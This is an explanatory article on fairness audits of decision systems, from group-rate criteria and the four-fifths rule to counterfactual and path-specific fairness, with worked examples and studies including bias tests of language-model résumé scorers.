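# Counterfactual Fairness Tests and the Limits of Fairness Benchmarks Under Distribution Shift

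## What a fairness audit measures

A fairness audit examines how a decision system treats people who differ in a protected attribute, such as race, sex or age. Law or policy forbids treating people unequally because of these attributes. The system may be a statistical model that scores loan applicants, a program that ranks résumés, or a general-purpose language model that an employer uses to shortlist applicants. Auditors give the system cases and study its outputs.

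Auditors can test a decision system for fairness in two ways. They can compare groups, checking whether men and women get the favourable decision equally often or suffer mistakes equally often. They can also change a single applicant's protected attribute and see whether the decision changes. Both approaches are older than machine learning. Researchers argued over numerical definitions of fair selection in the 1960s and 1970s, after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and economists sent matched résumés to human recruiters well before researchers used them to test language models.

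### Group rates and the criteria built on them

Suppose an employer runs a model on 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups, and somebody knows which applicants are qualified, meaning that they would do the job well. The figures are invented.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 24 |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 14 |
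| Total selected | 50 | 38 |

Write Y = 1 for a qualified applicant, Ŷ = 1 for a selected one, and A = a for membership of group a. The expression P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) then means the share of group a that the model selects. Four rates describe each column of the table:

- The base rate, P(Y = 1 | A = a), is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true. It is 50% in Group 1 and 30% in Group 2.
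- The selection rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), is the share that receives the favourable decision: 50% and 38%.
- The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), is the share of qualified applicants whom the model selects. That is 40 out of 50 and 24 out of 30, or 80% in both groups.
- The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), is the share of unqualified applicants whom the model selects. That is 10 out of 50 and 14 out of 70, or 20% in both.

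Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, so that P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2). This model fails it by 12 percentage points. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, so that P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 2) for both y = 1 and y = 0. The model meets it exactly. Predictive parity requires that people selected from each group be equally likely to be qualified, so that P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 2). The model fails this too, because 40 of the 50 people selected from Group 1 are qualified (80%), compared with 24 of the 38 from Group 2 (63%).

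Better engineering would not remove the conflict. A group's selection rate follows from its other three rates:

selection rate = true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

The selection rate for Group 2 is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. When base rates differ, a model with equalized odds can also reach demographic parity only if its true and false positive rates are equal. Such a model selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which makes it useless. With unequal base rates, a model that selects any qualified people can have both equalized odds and predictive parity only if it never selects an unqualified person.

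This arithmetic was central to a well-known dispute over COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants, a difference in false positive rates. The developer, Northpointe, defended the tool largely on grounds of predictive parity. Each side could cite a recognised definition of fairness.

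The criteria also differ in the data they require. An auditor can compute selection rates from only a list of applicants and decisions, but error rates also require Y, and an employer seldom learns how the people it turned away would have performed.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for selection rates comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), adopted jointly with three other federal bodies. An auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. For the 200 applicants the ratio is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76, so a model can satisfy equalized odds exactly and still fall below the threshold. The rule covers race, sex and ethnic groups, but not age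 or disability, which fall under other statutes.

The 0.8 line is a rule of thumb. Under the EEOC text, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact when it comes from small numbers and is not statistically significant. In the example, if the model selected both groups at the same underlying rate of 44%, chance alone would produce a gap of 12 points or more about 9% of the time, so the gap is not significant at the customary 5% level. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same percentages, chance would produce such a gap less than once in a million trials. A ratio above 0.8 may still amount to adverse impact if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms. Selection rates of 50% and 45% give a ratio of 0.90, but with 5,000 applicants in each group the gap is about five standard errors wide. That is statistically significant, but whether five points matter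 in practice is a question of judgement.

When the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may look at a longer period or at how the same procedure performed in similar circumstances elsewhere. If an employer kept no records and a group is under-represented in the job, agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

An audit's result also depends on which stage of hiring it measures. Under the Guidelines' "bottom line" provision, agencies usually leave the individual steps alone if the whole process shows no adverse impact. If a résumé screener passes 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another, and interviewers then hire 20 from each group, the whole process has an impact ratio of 1.0 even though the screener's own ratio is 0.67. Another employer who buys the screener may have interviewers who do not offset that disparity.

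### Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes

None of these group measures shows whether a particular person would have fared differently as a member of the other group. Suppose the model in the table uses only the score on a work-sample test and selects everyone above 70. Its input includes neither the applicant's group nor a proxy for it, meaning a feature such as a name or a college that carries information about the group. Changing the group on any of the 200 files while keeping the score the same doesn't change the decision. The model passes this check for every applicant, but its impact ratio is still 0.76.

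Now suppose the employer dislikes that ratio and lowers the pass mark for Group 2 to 64, which lets in twelve more people. Both selection rates are now 50% and the ratio is 1.0. But each of the twelve owes the decision to group membership, since anyone in Group 1 with the same score stays out. The group check passes and the individual check fails. (Equalized odds has gone too, because true and false positive rates of 80% and 20% would put Group 2 at 38.)

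US employment law calls the first kind of wrong disparate treatment, which means acting against a person because of a protected attribute. It calls the second disparate impact, which means a practice that is neutral on its face but falls more heavily on one group. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), traces disparate-impact liability under Title VII to the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The employer in that case required a high school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. Both requirements had a disparate impact on Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Lower courts had found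 no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled against the employer, holding that Title VII reaches practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

Since Congress amended the statute in 1991, a disparate impact claim has had three steps. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaska salmon cannery pointed out that the cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and the staff in other jobs mostly white. The Court held that such statistics were not enough without a specific practice behind them. An audit of one screening tool is therefore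 closer to what a plaintiff needs than statistics on the whole workforce.

This law is now in dispute. In the same opinion, dated 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects regardless of likely intent, and so pressure employers to make decisions based on race. The employer with two pass marks is a small example of this. The Office's example is New Haven, Connecticut, whose fire department had to choose between keeping the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better, which risked a disparate-impact claim, and discarding them because of the candidates' race. Under the Office's reading, disparate impact remains only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination, and tests are presumed to be job related. The Justice Department therefore told businesses that they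 may use aptitude tests, SAT scores and criminal-background checks without fear of violating Title VII merely because results differ between groups.

The statute itself has not changed. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims, and some states and cities require bias audits of automated hiring tools, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (July 2026). The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule rescinding the Guidelines' interpretive provisions in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, though such dates often slip. Employers would be unwise to stop calculating impact ratios, which require only simple division and do not depend on how a federal agency interprets the result.

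### Matched pairs, from recruiters to models

Selection rates cannot show whether an employer treats similar applicants the same, because real applicants from two groups differ in many ways. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) avoided this problem by sending employers matched résumés from fictitious applicants. Some had distinctively white names and others distinctively Black names, so a difference in replies would reflect the response to the name. The résumés with white names received more replies.

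*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, by Kline, Rose and Walters, reports a later and much larger experiment. It came out as a working paper in 2021 and in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022. Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to jobs posted around the country by 108 of the largest US employers. They assigned the applicants' characteristics at random, so the two sets of applications were alike on average in everything but the name. Distinctively Black names reduced the probability of employer contact by 2.1 percentage points.

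The gap varied around that average, with a standard deviation between companies of 1.9 points, so a firm one standard deviation above the mean had a gap of about 4 points and a firm one below had almost none. Kline and colleagues found no significant average gap between male and female applicants, but that gap also varied between companies, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States* notes that some firms favoured women and others favoured men. These preferences cancelled out in the total, so an auditor who looked only at the overall figure would have passed every firm.

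A gap in percentage points also differs from an impact ratio. If employers contacted 10% of the applicants with white names, a shortfall of 2.1 points would give a ratio of 0.79, just under the four-fifths line. If they contacted 50%, the same shortfall would give 0.96. Neither 10% nor 50% is the experiment's actual contact rate. Because the ratio depends on the contact rates, an audit should report those rates along with any summary of them.

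A matched-pair test applies the same design to software by giving a model two inputs that differ only in cues to a protected attribute and comparing the outputs. A recruiter who has read one version of a résumé can't judge the other independently, so economists' field experiments have to compare averages over many applications, whereas an auditor can submit both versions to the same model and measure the effect on a single résumé. Counterfactual fairness is a more demanding form of the same idea. It requires a prediction to have the same distribution as it would have had if the person's attribute had been different, with the attribute's effects traced through a causal model.

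The economists had their own advantage because they sent applications to real vacancies, where they reached whoever was hiring that week. An auditor of a model usually writes the test cases and runs them outside the workplace.

### Test cases and the people a model meets

Many audits rely on a fairness benchmark, a fixed set of test cases on which auditors score how a model treats different groups. Because the cases stay the same, a developer can compare this year's model with last year's, and a buyer can compare models from two vendors. The score, however, measures the model's behavior only on those cases.

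Distribution shift is a difference between the people or inputs in the test data and those the model is used on. For example, applicants may come from another region or labour market, or write longer résumés than those in the test set. The 1978 Guidelines already allowed for one form of shift. Under them, a low impact ratio may not count as adverse impact where special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates different from the usual one. In the example at the start of this section, Group 2's selection rate of 38% depended on its base rate as well as on the model, so a recruiting drive that changed who applied would move the impact ratio even if the model stayed the same.

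Auditors test a model on the cases they have, but an employer, a bank or a hospital then uses it on other people. If the model passes the test, what can we conclude about its fairness in use?

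## Defining the counterfactual with a causal model

Suppose a lender rejects an applicant, and an auditor asks whether the lender would have accepted the same person as a member of another racial group. The auditor first has to decide what else would have been different. Race may have affected where the applicant grew up, went to school and how much their first job paid, and the applicant's file may reflect each of these. An auditor who changes only the race field assumes that race had no effect on the rest of the file. Counterfactual fairness requires the auditor to state those effects in a causal model and derive the comparison from it.

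### The formal definition

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, start from a structural causal model. This is a set of equations stating how each variable follows from its causes and from unobserved background factors. A predictor is counterfactually fair if the following holds for every person and every possible prediction y:

P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

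- A is the protected attribute. The person's actual value is a, and a′ is any other value that A could take.
- X stands for the other observed facts about people, and x for this person's values.
- U stands for the background factors, which influence X but which no observed variable causes.
- Ŷ is the prediction or decision.
- A←a′ means that the analyst fixes A at a′ and lets the change run through every equation that depends on A.
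- The vertical bar means "given".

The left side describes the actual world, and the right side describes a world in which the person's attribute had been a′ all along. Both sides condition on the same x and a because these observed values are the only evidence about U.

A weaker rule would require only that the average prediction be the same whether everyone's attribute were a or a′. Kusner and colleagues reject this rule because a model could satisfy it while treating half of the people much worse and the other half much better. Opposite preferences cancelled out in the same way across the employers in Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment.

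The definition doesn't require good predictions. Silva (2024), who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that a lender that tossed a coin for every application would be counterfactually fair. This example also helps explain why the formula compares probabilities, since two tosses for the same applicant can land differently even though the chances are equal. A language model that samples its answers can vary in the same way.

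Some critics object that nobody can intervene on race or sex, so their "effects" have no clear meaning. Kusner and colleagues reply that race is shorthand for many more specific things, some of which people can change. Randomising the names on job applications, for instance, intervenes on the race that an employer perceives. A test based on names measures only the effect of perceived race, not any earlier effect of race on the applicant's schooling or work history.

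### Computing a counterfactual in three steps

Take an invented admissions score:

Score = 60 + U − 8A

Here U covers everything about an applicant that has nothing to do with group membership, and belonging to the group with A = 1 costs eight points. A model looks only at the score and accepts anyone with 60 or more. An applicant with A = 1 scores 55, and the model rejects the application. The auditor computes the counterfactual as follows:

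1. **Infer the background factors.** Since 55 = 60 + U − 8, U must be 3. Kusner and colleagues call this step abduction.
2. **Set the attribute.** The auditor replaces A = 1 with A = 0 and keeps U at 3.
3. **Recompute everything downstream.** The score becomes 60 + 3 − 0 = 63, and the model accepts.

The decision depends on the attribute, so the model is not counterfactually fair. The decision also depends on the attribute for every applicant with A = 1 who scores at least 52 but less than 60.

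The model fails the causal test, even though it passes the simple test from the previous section for every applicant. The simple test switches only the recorded group, which the model doesn't use as an input, so the score stays at 55.

A model can also pass the causal test and fail the simple one. Suppose the admissions office replaces the model with one that accepts an applicant when Score + 8A is at least 60, which is the same as requiring U to be at least 0. This model is counterfactually fair under the equation above. But if the auditor switches the recorded attribute on our applicant's file and leaves the score at 55, the sum drops from 63 to 55 and the model rejects the applicant.

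In effect it has a pass mark of 52 for one group and 60 for the other, much like the employer in the previous section who lowered the pass mark for Group 2. This corrects a disadvantage if group membership really lowers applicants' scores by eight points; otherwise it creates a preference. US employment law may treat two pass marks as disparate treatment in either case.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car insurer. Aggressive driving causes both accidents and a taste for red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars more than others do but drive no more aggressively, so pricing on colour alone overcharges them. Suppose A indicates membership of that group, U is aggressiveness, the preference for red cars is X = A + U, and accident costs are Y = 2U, with coefficients invented for illustration. A regression of Y on X alone gives a prediction that rises with A. A regression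 on both X and A gives 2X − 2A, which equals 2U and does not change with A, so the insurer has to use race to remove its effect from the prediction.

This remedy works only for that causal structure. In another of the paper's examples, race affects which neighbourhood (X) people live in, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods leads to more arrests (Y), so X influences Y directly. If Y = 2U + X, the regression on X and A gives 3X − 2A, which equals 3U + A. This prediction changes with A, so it is not counterfactually fair.

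### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The data contain each student's race, sex, grade-point average before law school (GPA), entrance exam score (LSAT) and first-year average grade. They aimed to predict the first-year average without race or sex affecting the prediction. Because they believed that race and sex influence GPA, LSAT and first-year grades, they could not use any of the observed features directly.

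They built two fair predictors. For "Fair K", they assumed that a student's race, sex and hidden knowledge K together determine GPA, LSAT and first-year grades. They estimated K for each student and predicted from K alone. For "Fair Add", they predicted GPA and LSAT from race and sex, kept the residuals (the part of each score that race and sex do not account for) and predicted from those. They trained every predictor on 80% of the students and tested it on the rest.

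| Predictor | Information used | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair predictors' errors were 5% and 6% larger than those of the predictor with all features.

To test the two ordinary predictors, Kusner and colleagues assumed the knowledge model was true and generated student data from it, using both actual and altered values of race and sex. The Full predictor's results shifted when race changed. Because GPA and LSAT carry the effect of race, the Unaware predictor's results also shifted, but by less. Changing sex made little difference to either predictor because the fitted model had only a weak link from sex to GPA and almost none to LSAT.

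Fair K passes this test by construction, because race has no influence on K in the assumed model. The experiment therefore measures how much predictive accuracy is lost by requiring fairness if the causal model is right. It gives no evidence that a single quantity called knowledge underlies students' grades.

The lost accuracy also raises a practical objection. A student who faced obstacles before law school may still face them there, so a prediction that removes the effect of race can overstate the grades the student will get. Silva grants that an offer ending in failure, or a loan ending in default, may not help the recipient, but answers that institutions could carry more of the risk, for example through public funds for lenders or easier transfers between degree programmes.

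### Changing one field or everything downstream

Most audits of tabular data (records with one column per feature) have no written causal model. The auditor can change the protected field alone or also change the features that depend on it. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, built counterfactual pairs both ways for two prediction tasks. One task was to estimate the risk of urinary tract infection in young children from the seven binary features of a clinical tool called UTICalc. The other was to predict reoffending among 6,172 defendants in the COMPAS data from race, sex, age and counts of earlier offences. TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, made both sets of predictions.

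Anderson and colleagues' "flip" pairs differ only in the race field. For the other pairs, they gave a small language model each record and asked what the record would look like had the person's race been different. They told the model to change only features that race could plausibly affect and to avoid stereotypes. They then discarded pairs that broke the dependencies a causal discovery algorithm had inferred between features in the data. This left 271 of 398 pairs for UTICalc and 2,853 of 3,696 for COMPAS.

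They used each set of pairs to compute a direction in the network's internal activations that carried information about race, then shifted the activations along that direction to weaken race's influence. They tested each direction on both tasks and measured how much the predicted probability still differed between the two versions of a record.

| Pairs used to find the direction | Change in the gap on UTICalc | Change in the gap on COMPAS |
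|---|---|---|
| UTICalc, flip | −0.154 | −0.089 |
| COMPAS, flip | −0.125 | +0.165 |
| UTICalc, language model | −0.021 | −0.018 |
| COMPAS, language model | −0.088 | −0.046 |

Directions from flip pairs had larger effects, but the one from UTICalc lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points, and the one from COMPAS widened the gap on its own task. Directions from the language model's pairs always reduced the gap and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. Anderson and colleagues suggest that flipping one field can produce records unlike any real person's, so that part of the measured difference reflects the unrealistic record rather than race. They add that the two sets of pairs differ in size and filtering, so the comparison does not isolate this cause.

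The language model's pairs still depend on an unwritten causal model, made up of the language model's guesses and the discovery algorithm's assumptions, which include linear relationships and no hidden common causes. Binary features such as those in UTICalc fit the linear assumption poorly. Each change the language model makes to a field implies a causal claim, so an auditor should read a sample of the changes. In the COMPAS data, for example, the count of earlier offences should change only if race affected whom the police arrested or how the courts charged them. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to pairs of prompts that differ only in demographic wording.

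### What no data can settle

In the admissions example, the auditor concluded that our applicant would have scored 63. That conclusion relied on the equation's implicit assumption that U would have been 3 in either group. Each person could instead have two background values, U₁ for a life in the group with A = 1 and U₀ for a life in the other, because the strengths that help someone do well in one group's circumstances may differ from those that help in the other's.

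We assume U₀ and U₁ each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. Our applicant has U₁ = 3, and what we can infer about U₀ from this depends on the correlation between U₀ and U₁.

| Correlation between U₁ and U₀ | Expected score with A = 0 | Chance of scoring 60 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 62.7 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 61.5 | 64% |
| 0 | 60 | 50% |
| −1 | 57 | 0% |

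All five rows imply the same distribution of scores in each group, so they cannot be distinguished with any amount of applicant data. Even an experiment that randomly assigned people to groups would not help, because each person would still have only one score. Kusner and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. They described the untestable part of a causal model as conjecture, to be revised if new measurements contradict it.

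A negative correlation seems implausible for exam scores, since ability and effort should raise scores in any group, but the auditor should record this as a judgement about the world.

### Measuring the dependence on the model

Auditors can at least find out how much a result would change if an assumption were wrong. This is called sensitivity analysis. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, apply it to hidden common causes. In the law school data, for example, private tutoring might raise both GPA and LSAT without appearing in any column. Their procedure has four steps:

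1. Fit a causal model without hidden common causes, and train a fair predictor on its residuals.
2. Fit a second causal model in which the residuals of GPA and LSAT have a chosen correlation, p.
3. Use the second model to generate each student's scores under a different race.
4. Give those scores to the predictor, and average the squared change in its predictions.

The average is zero if the original causal model is right. On the law school data, it rose quickly as p moved away from zero, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the early jump comes from a slight misfit of the model and the late one from numerical instability. A second dataset, a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, produced a similarly shaped curve.

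In both datasets, the average was below the figures for ordinary predictors, whether or not they used race as an input. The comparison is loose because those figures measure how far the ordinary predictions are from the fair ones, not how much the ordinary predictions change with race.

The method is more useful in reverse. An auditor first decides how much unfairness would be unacceptable, then finds the weakest correlation that could produce it and asks experts in the field whether a hidden factor of that strength is plausible. The method does not test whether a student's residuals carry over unchanged to the counterfactual world (the top row of the table above), because every version of the causal model assumes that they do.

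Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, make fewer assumptions about the equations. They fix only the causal graph, which states which variables may influence which. They then sample many sets of equations that agree with the data and report the range containing 95% of the answers.

Applied to COMPAS scores, this approach gives wide ranges. If women with a misdemeanour charge and at most two earlier offences had been men, their chance of a high-risk score would have been between 8 and 47 percentage points higher. For women with a felony charge and more than two earlier offences, it would have been between 2 and 41 points lower. The direction of the effect is fairly clear in both groups.

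Rho and colleagues' result for race depends heavily on their causal graph. The graph they inferred from the data and background knowledge has no causal path from race to the score, so the counterfactual effect of race is exactly zero and COMPAS counts as counterfactually fair. Yet African-American defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than other defendants to receive a high-risk score. Rho and colleagues attribute this gap to unobserved factors linked to both race and the score, such as area of residence, and argue that it should still count as unfair. When they introduce their method, they draw a graph in which an arrow from race to a defendant's criminal record represents bias by judges. If the COMPAS graph included that arrow, it would no longer guarantee a zero effect.

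A developer who cannot choose between causal models can train a predictor to satisfy counterfactual fairness under several at once. *When Worlds Collide*, by Russell, Kusner and colleagues, does this by relaxing the definition so that changing the protected attribute may shift a prediction by more than a small amount ε only with a small probability δ. This protects against choosing the wrong model from the list, but only if the right one is on it.

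### The dispute over demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness is nearly equivalent to demographic parity, which an auditor can check by comparing selection rates. If the two were equivalent, an auditor would not need a causal model to test for counterfactual fairness.

Half of their argument is that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. For example, the admissions model that accepts anyone with U of at least 0 accepts the same share of each group if U has the same distribution in both. More generally, if predictions depend only on background factors that are independent of the protected attribute, the predictions are independent of it too.

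Silva accepts this for simple causal models but not in general. Counterfactual fairness lets a predictor use any feature that the protected attribute does not cause, and such a feature can still be more common in one group. COMPAS is a real example under Rho and colleagues' graph, where race has no effect but there is a gap of 25 points.

The other half of the argument shows how to turn any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, meaning its outputs have the same distribution in every group, into a counterfactually fair one. Rosenblatt and Witter define the background factor U as the original predictor's output, and define a new predictor that reports U. Since that output is independent of the protected attribute, it meets their requirement for a background factor. Changing the attribute while holding U fixed does not change the new predictor's output, so the new predictor is counterfactually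 fair.

Silva objects that calling a number a background factor does not make it a cause. The table of correlations illustrates the problem. The rule "accept if Score + 8A is at least 60" selects half of each group in every row, so it always satisfies demographic parity, but it is counterfactually fair only in the top row. This rule accepts our applicant, but with a correlation of 0.5, the applicant would have had only a 64% chance of acceptance as a member of the other group.

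Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a predictor with demographic parity can fail the counterfactual test once the causal model is fixed. Their theorem applies when the analyst may construct the model afterwards. An auditor cannot do this, because an audit concerns the causes that actually shaped people's files, so Silva's objection is decisive for audits.

Rosenblatt and Witter also repeated the law school experiment and added two simple methods that adjust each group's predictions to match the distribution for all students. In the table, a very small p-value means predictions differed between groups by more than chance would explain.

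| Predictor | Root mean squared error | p-value for equal predictions across groups |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.881 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |
| Race and sex left out | 0.933 | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.936 | 0.95 |
| Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.908 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Adjusted by group mean and spread | 0.919 | 0.98 |
| Adjusted by rank within group | 0.921 | 0.998 |

The simple adjustments achieved demographic parity with smaller errors than the knowledge model. They also keep students in the same order within each group, whereas the causal methods considerably reordered a sample of 40 Black men. Rosenblatt and Witter consider this stability an advantage. Silva replies that first-year grades are hard to predict from these data, so rankings will vary between methods whether or not the methods are fair.

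The row for the predictor built on residuals is the most informative for an auditor. This predictor is counterfactually fair under its own causal model, and that model implies equal predictions across groups, yet the predictions differed. The residuals were not independent of race and sex, so the causal model was wrong. Kusner and colleagues had noted that data can refute this implication. An auditor whose causal model implies demographic parity should compare the groups' predictions before computing any counterfactuals, because a clear difference means that either the predictor is not counterfactually fair or the causal model is wrong. Equal predictions do not establish counterfactual fairness, since the admissions rule produced them at every correlation in the earlier table.

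## Choosing which effects of the attribute count as unfair

In the 1970s the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women, yet individual departments admitted men and women at roughly equal rates. As Hu and Kohler-Hausmann recount in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), women more often applied to departments with many applicants for each place. Counterfactual fairness counts every effect of sex on admission as unfair, including any effect it had through where people applied. Someone who thinks a university is responsible only for how it handles the applications it receives needs a narrower test.

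Path-specific effects let an auditor test for only the unfair effects of an attribute. A path-specific effect is the part of an attribute's effect on an outcome that runs only through chosen causal routes. The auditor sorts the routes from the attribute to the decision into fair and unfair ones, then measures the effect that runs through the unfair ones.

### Splitting a gap between two routes

Suppose a hiring model scores applicants on their years of experience, Q, and a rating of their neighbourhood, N. In the causal diagram, arrows run from the protected attribute, A, to both Q and N, and from each of those to the score, Ŷ. No arrow runs directly from A to Ŷ, because the model does not receive A as an input.

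Applicants with A = 0 average six years of experience and a neighbourhood rating of 5. Applicants with A = 1 average four years and a rating of 4, and we assume that the attribute causes both differences. The score is

Ŷ = 30 + 4Q + 3N

so the groups average 69 and 58, a gap of 11 points. Write Q(a) and N(a) for the values that the two features would take if the attribute were a, and E for an average over people. The gap then splits as follows:

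Effect through N = E[Ŷ(Q(0), N(1))] − E[Ŷ(Q(0), N(0))] = 66 − 69 = −3

Effect through Q = E[Ŷ(Q(1), N(1))] − E[Ŷ(Q(0), N(1))] = 58 − 66 = −8

The figure of 66 describes a combination typical of neither group, with the experience of one and the neighbourhoods of the other.

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, turn this into a standard for individual decisions. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the attribute differed only along the unfair routes. The auditor follows the three-step computation from the previous section but switches the attribute only on the chosen arrows. (Chiappa published the conference version alone in 2019.)

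For example, an applicant with A = 1, five years of experience and a neighbourhood rating of 4 scores 62, below the employer's pass mark of 70.

| Routes counted as unfair | Score after correction | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | Reject |
| Neighbourhood | 65 | Reject |
| Neighbourhood and experience | 73 | Accept |

The rejection is fair to this applicant if the employer may use experience without correcting for the attribute's effect on it, and unfair otherwise. The last row is ordinary counterfactual fairness. The survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the path-specific definition reduces to counterfactual fairness when every route counts as unfair.

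Chiappa and Gillam correct the affected features and keep them in the model. In the second row, the applicant's rating rises from 4 to 5. This removes the group's average disadvantage but keeps the other information the rating gives about the applicant. Earlier methods lost that information because they averaged over such features or cancelled them out of the prediction.

Their method also covers an unfair effect that passes through a permitted feature. Suppose that better neighbourhoods have more employers nearby, so that each rating point adds half a year of experience. The group averages stay as they were, but the neighbourhood route now includes some of the missing experience:

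Unfair effect = (A → N) × [(N → Ŷ) + (N → Q) × (Q → Ŷ)] = −1 × [3 + 0.5 × 4] = −5

That leaves −6 for the permitted route instead of −8. The applicant data would show experience and neighbourhood rising together within each group, but family wealth could produce the same pattern by raising both. In that case the original split would be correct. An auditor needs evidence from outside the data to choose between the two diagrams.

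Real diagrams have many more variables. Plečko and Bareinboim's *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022, final version 2024) sorts them into four groups: the attribute, the outcome, mediators that the attribute may affect, and confounders that vary with the attribute but aren't caused by it. An auditor can then separate direct, indirect and spurious differences without drawing every arrow inside each group. Spurious differences come from the confounders. The paper also splits the indirect and spurious parts variable by variable, because the law may permit a decision to depend on one mediator or confounder but not another.

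### PopResume

*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) applied path-specific effects to models that score résumés. This required a new kind of test case because collections of real résumés usually omit the applicant's race and sex, and many existing tests insert different names into the same résumé. Education and experience are then identical across groups, so these tests cannot measure the effect that runs through qualifications.

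The dataset, which came out in March 2026, contains 60,884 synthetic résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. Yu and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They sampled employed people aged 18 to 44 from the 2023 American Community Survey, taking each person's sex, race, age, state and education.
2. They estimated years of experience with a model trained on a long-running household survey, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, and added random variation.
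3. They drew first names from Social Security records according to sex and age, and surnames from census data according to race.
4. They used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé with fictional schools and employers.

They then defined two indirect routes. The "business necessity" route runs through education and experience. The "redlining" route runs through name and state, and is named after the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Any effect outside both routes counts as direct.

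When features interact, the share of the score difference attributed to each depends on which one the analyst changes first. If the invented hiring score were Q × N, for example, the average applicants of the two groups would score 30 and 16. Changing N first would give −6 for N and −8 for Q, while changing Q first would give −4 for N and −10 for Q. Yu and colleagues average the two orders, which here would give −5 for N and −9 for Q.

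The study tested seven models, all released before 2026, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current screening tools. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o-mini read the résumés as text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2-8B and GPT-4o read them as images, with and without a synthetic photo of the applicant. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite did both. Each model received a job description and scored each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100. This produced 120 sets of results across occupations, formats and the two attributes. Four of them appear below, with positive numbers favouring men or white applicants.

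| Model and occupation | Attribute | Total effect | Direct | Name and state | Education and experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, software developers | Sex | −0.03 | −0.88 | −0.78 | +1.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini, accountants | Race | +0.12 | +0.02 | −1.12 | +1.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini, construction labourers | Race | +0.35 | +0.07 | −0.01 | +0.29 |
| InternVL2-8B with photos, construction labourers | Sex | +7.16 | +7.36 | −0.39 | +0.19 |

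For software developers, the total effect of sex is indistinguishable from zero, so an auditor who measured only that would report equal treatment. Splitting the effect by route shows that men gained 1.63 points from their education and experience, while the other two routes gave women an advantage of 1.66 points.

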